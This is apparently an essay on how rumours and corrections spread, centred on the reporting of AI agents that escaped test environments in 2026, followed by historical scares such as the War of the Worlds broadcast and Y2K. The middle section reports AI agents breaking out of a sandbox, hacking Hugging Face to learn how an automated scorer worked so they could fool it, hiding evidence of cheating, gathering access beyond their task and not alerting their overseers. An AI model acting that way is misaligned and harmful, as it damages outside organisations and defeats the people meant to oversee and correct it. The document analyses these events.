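In experiments that DiFonzo described to Caplan, a refusal to comment made people more uncertain and more inclined to suspect a cover-up. The exception is a company that already had a no-comment policy when the rumour began, follows it strictly, and gives it as the reason for not commenting.

A "no comment" policy has to cover every rumour, whether true or false. Suppose a lab faces 100 rumours, of which 10 are true. If it denies 70 of the false ones and says "no comment" to the other 30 rumours, anyone who hears "no comment" should raise their estimate that the rumour is true from 10% to 33%, because 10 of those 30 are true. If the lab says "no comment" to all 100, the estimate should stay at 10%. Even one denial weakens the policy, because people can then ask why the lab didn't deny the next rumour.

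Economists call a more general version of this argument unravelling. If companies can prove the quality of their products, the best company will do so. The second-best would then look worse than it is if it stayed silent, so it discloses too, and this continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by speaking. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game and found that it only partly works. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence.

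This seems to contradict DiFonzo's experiments, in which silence made people suspicious, probably because a rumour had already told them what the company might be hiding. Nobody in the game had made an accusation. If that explains the difference, a lab can often stay silent about an incident without consequences until somebody outside hears of it, after which its silence makes people suspicious.

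OpenAI does not always stay silent about rumours. It declined to comment to Reuters about Q* in 2023, but its chief executive publicly denied a rumour in January 2025.

### Altman's denial of January 2025

The rumour that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, or even superintelligence, rested partly on Gwern Branwen's post. People also pointed to teasers by OpenAI's own employees, according to Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. On 20 January Altman replied on X, "Twitter hype is out of control again," and added, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He said OpenAI had some "cool stuff" coming but that people should cut their expectations by "100x".

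By DiFonzo's standards this was a fairly good denial. It was quick, named the rumour, and contradicted two specific claims. It was also more believable because it went against Altman's interest in excitement about OpenAI's products. But it contained no evidence, no outsider vouched for it, and "AGI" is vague enough that a determined believer could decide Altman was using a stricter definition. The promise of "cool stuff" also gave people something new to speculate about.

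Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had tried a different approach three days earlier. He complained of "vague AI hype", said there were good reasons for optimism, and added that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". This gave people another explanation for the staff's excitement, that their new method was promising but at an early stage.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who believed the rumour changed their minds. Nolan's summary says that Altman had "shut down" the hype, but the article says only that he was trying to calm it. The article also suggests that the OpenAI posts were partly a response to reports that AI labs were hitting a wall. A reader who had heard those reports could take a denial of AGI as a sign that progress had stalled, a different rumour that turned out to be wrong.

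Altman's main difficulty was his own record. Besides the strawberry photograph and the claim to know how to build AGI, he had posted a six-word story earlier that month, "near the singularity; unclear which side". His followers had learned to look for hidden meanings in his posts, and some could easily read a denial as another hint. The same record makes it harder for people to judge the company's warnings that a model is dangerous.

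The first part of the denial soon proved correct, since OpenAI released its deep research agent in February, not AGI. The second part is harder to check because it concerned models inside the company, but nothing OpenAI released over the following months suggested that it had been hiding AGI in January.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking prepares people before they meet a false claim, usually by showing them a weakened example of a misleading technique and explaining how it works. This avoids the problem of late corrections. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published a test of short videos about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language, including a trial on YouTube with about 22,000 people. Viewers tested within a day of watching were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. The gain is modest, and recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than resisting it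 in an exciting post.

Prebunking can also make people too suspicious. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach players about misinformation, and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any news false, including true news. A campaign against stories of escaping AI in early 2026 might have made its audience less likely to believe OpenAI's disclosure in July.

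A safer kind of prebunking would teach people to look for the qualifiers that retellings tend to drop, such as "in a test". This habit is useful whether the claim is true or false. Labs could help by putting the qualifiers in the first sentence of a report, where they are harder to leave out.

### Correction by chatbot

A chatbot can answer the particular reasons a person gives for believing something, which a published fact-check can't do. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, so the facts seem to have caused the reduction.

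Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot false news on their own. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

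The study is good evidence that the participants didn't learn the skill, since their accuracy at the start of each session didn't improve either. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot made them worse, because no comparison group did the same sessions without a chatbot, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness could explain part of the decline. Before the sessions, they also removed the 6 of 55 news items that the chatbot had misjudged, so the 21-point gain came from a chatbot that was right about every item it discussed.

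Chatbots sometimes get fresh rumours wrong. From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about the claims it was checking, just before it published each article and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, several models said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

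After publication, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave correct answers about it. Other models kept repeating their mistakes about different claims. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated the false claim that he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers that differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tested them. These are fair reasons not to treat the 39 errors as typical. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find. In the first hours after an escape claim appears, a chatbot may find little except the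 posts spreading it.

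## How the escapes disclosed in summer 2026 were reported and doubted

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI models left OpenAI's test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The public learned about it in stages over six weeks, and several early accounts were wrong on important points. When the first announcement appeared, OpenAI did not know its models were responsible.

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

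On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions but didn't know which model had carried them out. The company mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and a freely downloadable model without restrictions. It assumed an attacker in both cases and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not raise the possibility that a lab had lost control of a test. Before anyone had named a lab, one reader commented that this was "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was Terminator 3.

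OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alert on 19 July then led its staff to unusual activity in the company's own research systems. They saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials (the digital keys to accounts) among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intruder, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as a favourite detail.

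OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own models on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It announced this the next day in a statement that described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but a reader could easily take this wording to mean that OpenAI had caught that attack.

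Axios noted that OpenAI had described a separate incident a day earlier. In that incident, an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone who heard about both incidents in the same week could have merged them into one story.

### Six weeks of demands and reports

The statement of 21 July left many questions open, and experts soon asked them in public. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another company, asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. The following day, Hugging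 Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, and also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

This fits Shibutani's view that rumours grow when demand for news exceeds the official supply. Even people who had helped found or govern OpenAI had to ask it publicly for basic facts.

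Hugging Face then published a 23-page technical timeline, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the timeline to 27 July, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published a month later, dates it to 29 July. The earlier date is more plausible, because the first article appeared on 29 July and Forlini describes in it reading the timeline the night before.

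OpenAI published its full account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research released their assessment the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that one or two agents had previously been thought to be involved.

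The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This is much better evidence than a company's own summary, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

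Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

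### What the early accounts got wrong

The reports from late July and August corrected the first accounts in several ways. One correction is in Greenblatt (2026), a shorter post that summarises the joint assessment under the same title.

| Early claim | What later reports established |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July: an attacker was using an unknown model | The agents were OpenAI's own, and nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. |
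| OpenAI, 21 July: its security team discovered the activity internally | OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems. Comparing notes with Hugging Face revealed the connection. |
| OpenAI, 21 July: a "pre-release model" took part | It was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. |
| OpenAI, 21 July: GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, also took part | This was true, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. |
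| Early coverage: one or two agents attacked | About 700 did, according to Wijk and colleagues. |
| OpenAI, 21 July: the models wanted the solutions to the test | They could already produce the answers. Most wanted to learn how the test was scored. |
| Reuters, 28 July: an agent also got into the systems of Modal, a cloud company | It got into an application that one of Modal's customers was running. Modal's own platform was intact. |
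| Forlini, 29 July: the models may not have thought of it as cheating | Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. |

Some of these corrections, such as the one about the number of agents, made the incident look worse, and others, such as the one about Modal, made it look milder. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that the public account changed because the evidence did, and that Hugging Face's first notice had expressed the right level of certainty. Dubach also warns against reading too much into reassuring findings, because data may have left the system even if investigators see no large theft in the logs they reviewed.

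People are most likely to miss the correction about the agents' motive, because the early version made such a good story. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, compared the agent to a student who leaves a locked exam room and breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. The comparison was reasonable given what OpenAI had announced.

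But within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to answer any task in the test. They worried that an automated scorer would also read how they got the answers and fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The answer-key story isn't entirely wrong, since some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI adds that its own version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

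### How "rogue" entered the headlines

The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July or in Axios' report that day. By 22 July it was in the headlines of an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and a Scientific American article, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. On 23 July ABC News ran a headline about rogue models that "broke free from human control". All three headlines attribute the claim to OpenAI. A similar misattribution occurred in June, when Senator Warner's remark about Mythos was reported as a confirmation by the National Security Agency.

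Writers soon began using "rogue" without attributing it to anyone. On 28 July, Perrigo (2026) used it as plain description in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. In early August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported that a model "went rogue". Rep. Ted Lieu's office wrote in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models had "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". By 9 September, Kyrylenko (2026) had put the word in scare quotes in *The "Rogue AI" Scare*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American that presented the possibilities as "Threat, Hype, or New Globalist Push".

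Critics then blamed OpenAI for the word. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel paraphrased the company's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". OpenAI had not put it that way, but his complaint has some basis, because the statement covers what the models did in detail and has very little about who should have been watching them.

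### Which part of the dispute is about facts

Several experts rejected the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the agent had done what OpenAI asked: "It's not gone rogue. Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by NPR, objected that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that the AI had followed its instructions. Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, called the case an example of a badly specified goal and said the model "wasn't malicious", a remark that appears directly below Scientific American's headline about an agent that went rogue.

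Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* gives the fullest version of this argument. The test measures how well AI can attack computer systems, so a model that gets round restrictions and hacks a server is doing what the test is designed to bring out. Language models also often produce odd plans, which is why careful testers restrict what the surrounding software can do. Newport therefore attributes the incident to the company's carelessness rather than to a rogue agent. He cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI about this kind of accident and that its staff were unsurprised.

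Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed, telling Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals. Hobbhahn thought breaking into another firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test.

Both sides accepted that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and told its models to carry out advanced attacks within a test. Nobody suggested that an employee had told the models to attack Hugging Face. In July the two sides disagreed about whether the attack fell within the models' instructions, and the August reports provide good evidence that it did not. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent reasoning that hacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible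 and other agents were doing it, so it should continue. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

This evidence is incomplete because, as Forlini noted, OpenAI's report did not include the exact prompt it gave the agents. If the prompt was careless, the agents' doubts about it would reflect better on them and worse on OpenAI. Still, it is hard to argue that the agents were only following instructions, because so many of them recognised that they were not.

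The sceptics' doubts about malice were better supported. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to hide evidence of cheating, they were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. But some had also stopped working on their own tasks. OpenAI describes agents that began collecting access and information for the group, and quotes one that wrote "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This may still fit Torr's description of a model doing what it was optimised to do, but it doesn't fit Woodward's claim that the agent simply did what it was asked.

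The rest of the dispute is about what "rogue" means. Woodward seems to reserve the word for a machine that rebels, while Hobbhahn uses it for one that goes beyond its authority. A salesman who bribes a customer to meet a quota is pursuing his employer's goal but breaking its rules, and people could agree on every detail and still disagree about whether he had gone rogue. Readers can't tell from a headline which meaning the writer intended, and many will presumably think of rebellion.

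Calling the models rogue also does not settle who was to blame. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that a lab can be responsible for its models' behaviour without fully controlling them. OpenAI's technical report supports both points. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led staff to discover agents misusing an internal system during the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Newport was right that OpenAI had been careless, but the models could still have exceeded their instructions.

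### Was it a stunt?

Some people suspected OpenAI had turned a security failure into publicity, since a model that sounds frightening also sounds powerful to investors. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at Box, thought it made both OpenAI and Hugging Face look a little too good. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open AI.

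Hutchins and Bode criticised how OpenAI presented the incident, but both assumed that it happened. Hutchins thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in running such models without proper isolation or monitoring. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, ridiculed the stories of an AI that had "escaped confinement" but found the event itself fascinating.

Others were vaguer about what they doubted. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, accused the company of using "scare tactics to manipulate public opinion" and wrote that it was not yet clear whether the story would prove true. A Bluesky user quoted by Platformer called reports about the models "basically a marketing pitch". These articles and posts show what people suspected but provide no evidence that OpenAI staged the attack, although such suspicions can easily lead people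 to claim that it did.

Staging the attack with Hugging Face's help would have required the company to lie to its users about an intrusion, apologise for it, and make a false report to law enforcement. Without Hugging Face's help, OpenAI would have had to hack another company deliberately and then confess in public. Neither is impossible, but both seem far too risky for the benefit. Hugging Face also published first, without naming OpenAI, which would be an odd choice if the aim was to advertise OpenAI's models.

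Other companies also provided evidence. JFrog, which makes the software that the models exploited to reach the internet, confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. Modal confirmed that an agent had used a customer's application. OpenAI could in theory have selected or altered what it showed METR and Redwood, but arranging the records of three other companies would have been harder. OpenAI also admitted in its August account that staff had seen signs of trouble since May, which a company would be unlikely to invent to impress investors.

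The attack was close enough to what models could do that its difficulty was no reason to think a hoax more likely. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI had expected leading models to be capable of this kind of attack, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity tests.

The timing of a bill in Congress could still feed suspicion. On 23 July two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and named the incident as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced anything. The lawmakers were probably already working on the bill and added a timely example. The bill also seems poorly suited to a conspiracy to expose such incidents, because developers would have to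 report only certain serious events that happened outside structured testing, and it is doubtful that the Hugging Face attack would have qualified.

None of this shows why OpenAI chose the words it did. It may well have written its first statement with investors in mind, but the attack would still have been real.

### Corroboration or imitation?

In late July Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions into other organisations' systems, and a disclosure from Meta followed. On 25 September OpenAI announced the results of a wider review of its models' behaviour. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, relays that the company had notified "dozens of third parties", and that some affected websites belonged to governments and universities. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI had mentioned only a small number of cases beyond Hugging Face. Marcus complained that the company called attacks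 "interactions" and still gave no total. But the dozens included cases where a model might only have disrupted a website, and OpenAI classed most of the cases as less severe, so there were not dozens of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

By then OpenAI had also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the company's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and followed the escape in which the automatic shutdown failed. Monitoring did flag that escape within minutes, whereas in July agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test.

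People could read this run of disclosures in two ways. The article on Representative Lieu's website treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as corroborating each other, and as evidence that models get better at breaking free as they become more capable. In *When AI Escapes*, interruptrr describes a debate over whether the agents in the two cases were truly rogue, but widespread agreement that such attacks were only the beginning. Straight Arrow, however, had already compared OpenAI's announcement with the Mythos story from June, as another case of an AI company claiming that its product had carried out a big hack. A reader who accepted that comparison could see each further disclosure as another lab copying a successful advertisement. It is unclear how many people took each view.

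The imitation theory plausibly explains the timing of Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic found its intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement, and probably went looking because of it. A lab might also find it easier to admit to an incident once a competitor has done so. But imitation doesn't explain the intrusions themselves, because the earliest dated from April, three months before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack.

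Anthropic's disclosure is weaker corroboration of OpenAI's than it might appear. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face had detected its intruder and announced the attack before it knew who was responsible. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the public depends more on Anthropic's word. Together the disclosures are good evidence that a cybersecurity test can reach real companies' systems. But only OpenAI's shows a model breaking out of an environment that was meant to be closed, because Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake.

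## What earlier technology scares show

The long history of technology scares that came to nothing is a weaker reason to doubt the AI labs' 2026 disclosures than it looks, because people usually call an alarm a scare only after it turns out to be false. If it turns out to be true, they remember the disaster instead. For example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and her report isn't counted as a scare because she was right.

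A book about past technology panics can't show how often such alarms are false, because its writer picks only the false ones. If 30 out of 100 alarms were justified, the book would take its examples from the other 70. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a risk that didn't exist.

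Lists of disasters leave out false alarms, so they can't show how often rumours of disaster are true. For example, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported leaks of germs from laboratories between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community and 29 killed someone, but they leave out every rumour of a leak that proved unfounded.

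A fairer comparison needs alarms with different outcomes. The seven cases here show what made some alarms easier to judge than others, but they aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarms prove correct.

### The Martian broadcast

On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, in which simulated news bulletins described Martians landing in New Jersey and advancing on New York. The next day's newspapers said that the programme had terrified the country.

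The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril seemed to confirm this in a 1940 book, *The Invasion from Mars*. He estimated that 6 million people had listened and that 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed", which doesn't mean that they panicked, according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) describes how Cantril's colleague Herta Herzog interviewed frightened listeners in depth when their research project badly needed a publication to keep its funding. In The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, the historian A. Brad Schwartz accuses Cantril of deliberately including too many frightened people and ignoring survey data from listeners who knew the broadcast was fiction.

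Better evidence comes from the night itself, when the ratings company C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households and found only about 2% listening to the play, according to the Library of Congress (2016). None of those listeners described it as a news broadcast, according to WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic*. Cantril thought that at least a million listeners, a sixth of an audience of 6 million, believed America was under attack. If that were right, about 17 of Hooper's 100 or so listening households should have said they were hearing news.

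The Hooper survey's result of none in 100 is compatible with up to about 3% of listeners being fooled, which could mean tens of thousands of people. It also missed anyone who had run out of the house and so couldn't answer the telephone. In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (2018), Pooley and Socolow put the number who fled outside at fewer than 50, on a generous reading of later research. The survey can't support a figure that precise, but it rules out a mass panic.

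Wire services had built a national story out of scattered anecdotes. Many historians think newspapers were glad to discredit radio, their new competitor, though Schwartz doubts this because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. Reporters could easily have checked the story. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, journalists at the Long Island Daily Press called 50 people that night and found four listeners, none of them upset. The broadcast did little damage beyond jamming some telephone lines. Socolow writes in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that nobody died and that Life magazine staged its famous photograph of a farmer waiting for the aliens with a gun.

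Researchers then used the exaggerated panic as evidence about other panics. In their study of a scare in Seattle, *Diffusion and Belief in a Collective Delusion* (1958), the sociologists Nahum Medalia and Otto Larsen cited the Martian invasion as an example of a community losing touch with reality. A list of panics can therefore mislead both by leaving out justified alarms and by including a panic that hardly happened.

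### Seattle's windscreens

In the spring of 1954, drivers in Washington state noticed small pits in their windscreens and concluded that something was attacking their cars. *What Pitted Seattle's Glass?* (Gardner, 2020) describes how police blocked the roads out of the port of Anacortes and 75 marines spent five hours searching cars at a naval air station. By mid-April, people in Seattle had reported more than 3,000 damaged windscreens, and the mayor had asked President Eisenhower for help.

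People blamed the windscreen damage on vandals, cosmic rays, acid in the air and the eggs of sand fleas. The Oregon Statesman joked in *Windshield Cracking Spreads To 3rd County in Washington* (1954) that there were almost as many theories as damaged windscreens. The most popular explanation, radioactive fallout, was wrong but understandable. On 1 March the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was far more powerful than its designers expected, and the fallout had sickened 23 Japanese fishermen on a boat 80 miles away.

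Larsen's students telephoned 1,000 Seattle residents on 19 April, and 964 agreed to answer questions. Most had first heard of the pitting from a newspaper. Half blamed an "unusual physical agent", mostly the bomb tests.

Harley Bovee, a chemist at the University of Washington, tested the theories. Particles found near the cars weren't radioactive. Hydrofluoric acid gave glass a shiny glaze but no pits, and resin made pits that looked different from those on the cars. In June Bovee concluded that gravel and ordinary wear had made the marks over the life of each windscreen, which explained why cars with more mileage had more of them. WOSU (2015) reports that officials examined 15,000 cars and found damage on more than 3,000, or about one in five. Bovee and Larsen both observed that people had started looking at the glass itself. Before then, nobody had a reason to know how common pitting was.

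AI labs can produce a similar effect by searching old records, as Anthropic did in July 2026. A run of disclosures may therefore reflect more searching as well as more escapes. But unlike a pit in a windscreen, a computer log records when something happened, so a lab can show that an old intrusion was a real event.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In October 1979 a newspaper for Russian émigrés in Frankfurt reported a serious germ accident in the Soviet Union, with no details. Early in 1980 the paper reported that an explosion at a secret military site near Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had released anthrax spores and killed about a thousand people. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat, and a state news agency dismissed the American accusations in an article titled "A Germ of Lying".

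*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reproduces the CIA's first assessments. In October 1979 its analysts had heard of 40 to 60 deaths but thought there was insufficient evidence to blame a weapons facility. Because of the rumours, intelligence staff then re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19. By 1980 the CIA considered the case circumstantial but compelling.

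The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, had sensible reasons for doubt. The intelligence came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. US officials were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson showed that the samples were bee droppings, as Wade (1994) recounts in a New York Times profile. In 1988 he judged the tainted-meat explanation plausible.

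It was false. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region in 1979 and was now Russia's president, acknowledged that a military accident had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team was then able to visit, and its paper *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Workers there had removed a clogged air filter and failed to replace it.

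The émigré newspaper was right about the place, the month, the disease and the military source. It was wrong about the explosion, and its death toll was far above the confirmed total of about 70. The official account had a more realistic death toll but was wrong about the cause, and it harmed local people. Dhawan and colleagues report that the authorities didn't tell city officials about the accident, that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records, and that the search for a culprit led to the killing of more than 100 stray dogs and other animals.

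Access to the city, the autopsy slides and the victims' addresses settled the question. Deciding whom to trust could not have settled it, because Meselson and American intelligence disagreed about both cases, and Meselson was right about yellow rain but, until 1992, wrong about the anthrax.

Dhawan and colleagues found misinformation and delayed official action in all seven of the laboratory leaks they studied closely. But they picked famous cases, and a cover-up helps make a case famous, so their finding doesn't show that cover-ups are likely in a typical leak.

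### One worm and one virus

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Morris meant it to spread quietly without damaging anything. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by making their machines falsely report a copy. The worm returned to the same machines more often than Morris had expected, and copies accumulated until computers across the early internet slowed to a halt.

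Within hours, system administrators knew something was wrong because their machines had stopped working. Programmers at several universities took the Morris worm apart and circulated repairs within days. A friend of Morris sent out an anonymous warning with advice on stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was too late to help. News reports said the worm had reached 6,000 computers. Another friend, Paul Graham, later recalled that this figure came from someone's guess that the internet had 60,000 machines and that a tenth of them were infected. Government auditors estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million.

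The alarm was justified even though its best-known number was a guess. The best-known number in the Michelangelo scare was also a guess, but about damage that hadn't happened yet. Michelangelo was a computer virus that spread on floppy disks and was due to destroy data on 6 March 1992, the artist's birthday. Journalists reported that it might strike 5 million computers, a figure that came from John McAfee, who sold antivirus software. Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't* quotes McAfee as saying, "I said, '50,000 to 5 million, take your pick,' and they did." Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a rival organisation, says he told reporters to expect no more than 10,000.

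Journalists found only a few thousand affected machines after the day passed, and one report of 2,400 at a single college was wrong. McAfee later estimated 10,000 worldwide by assuming that the victims who called him were 5% of the total.

Antivirus companies benefited from the scare. Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* notes that McAfee's firm, which had 12 employees, raised $42 million on the stock market later that year. McAfee maintained that the publicity had cost money in the short term because many callers weren't paying customers. He also said the press deserved a medal for preventing a disaster.

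The available numbers count against the claim that prevention limited the damage, although people did scan their computers before 6 March. McAfee's forecast relied on a study that had found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. At that rate, 37,500 of AT&T's 250,000 computers would have been infected, but the company reported two cases. Prevention could explain the difference only if staff had cleaned nearly every infected machine. More likely, the sites in the study were unusual, perhaps because people there had already suspected a problem.

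### The year 2000

The same argument about prevention arose on a much larger scale over the year 2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65. Engineers, consultants and governments warned that payments, power supplies and aircraft could fail on the same night. Estimates of global repair spending range from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

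Programmers could see the Y2K bug in the code, so its existence was never in doubt. It had also started causing failures before 2000. A greengrocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills in 1997 because the tills crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. People disagreed about how far the failures would spread.

There were only scattered faults after midnight. One of the more serious was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly classed more than 150 of them as being at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money had been wasted. Italy and other countries that had prepared late, and schools and small firms that had prepared little, had little more trouble than everyone else.

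This is the right sort of evidence because it compares people who prepared with people who didn't, but the comparison is imperfect. Small firms depended less than banks on old, complicated software. They also benefited from other people's work when they installed updated programs or used a bank whose systems had been repaired. Repairs to large financial and government systems probably prevented real trouble, while much of the checking of ordinary equipment probably achieved little.

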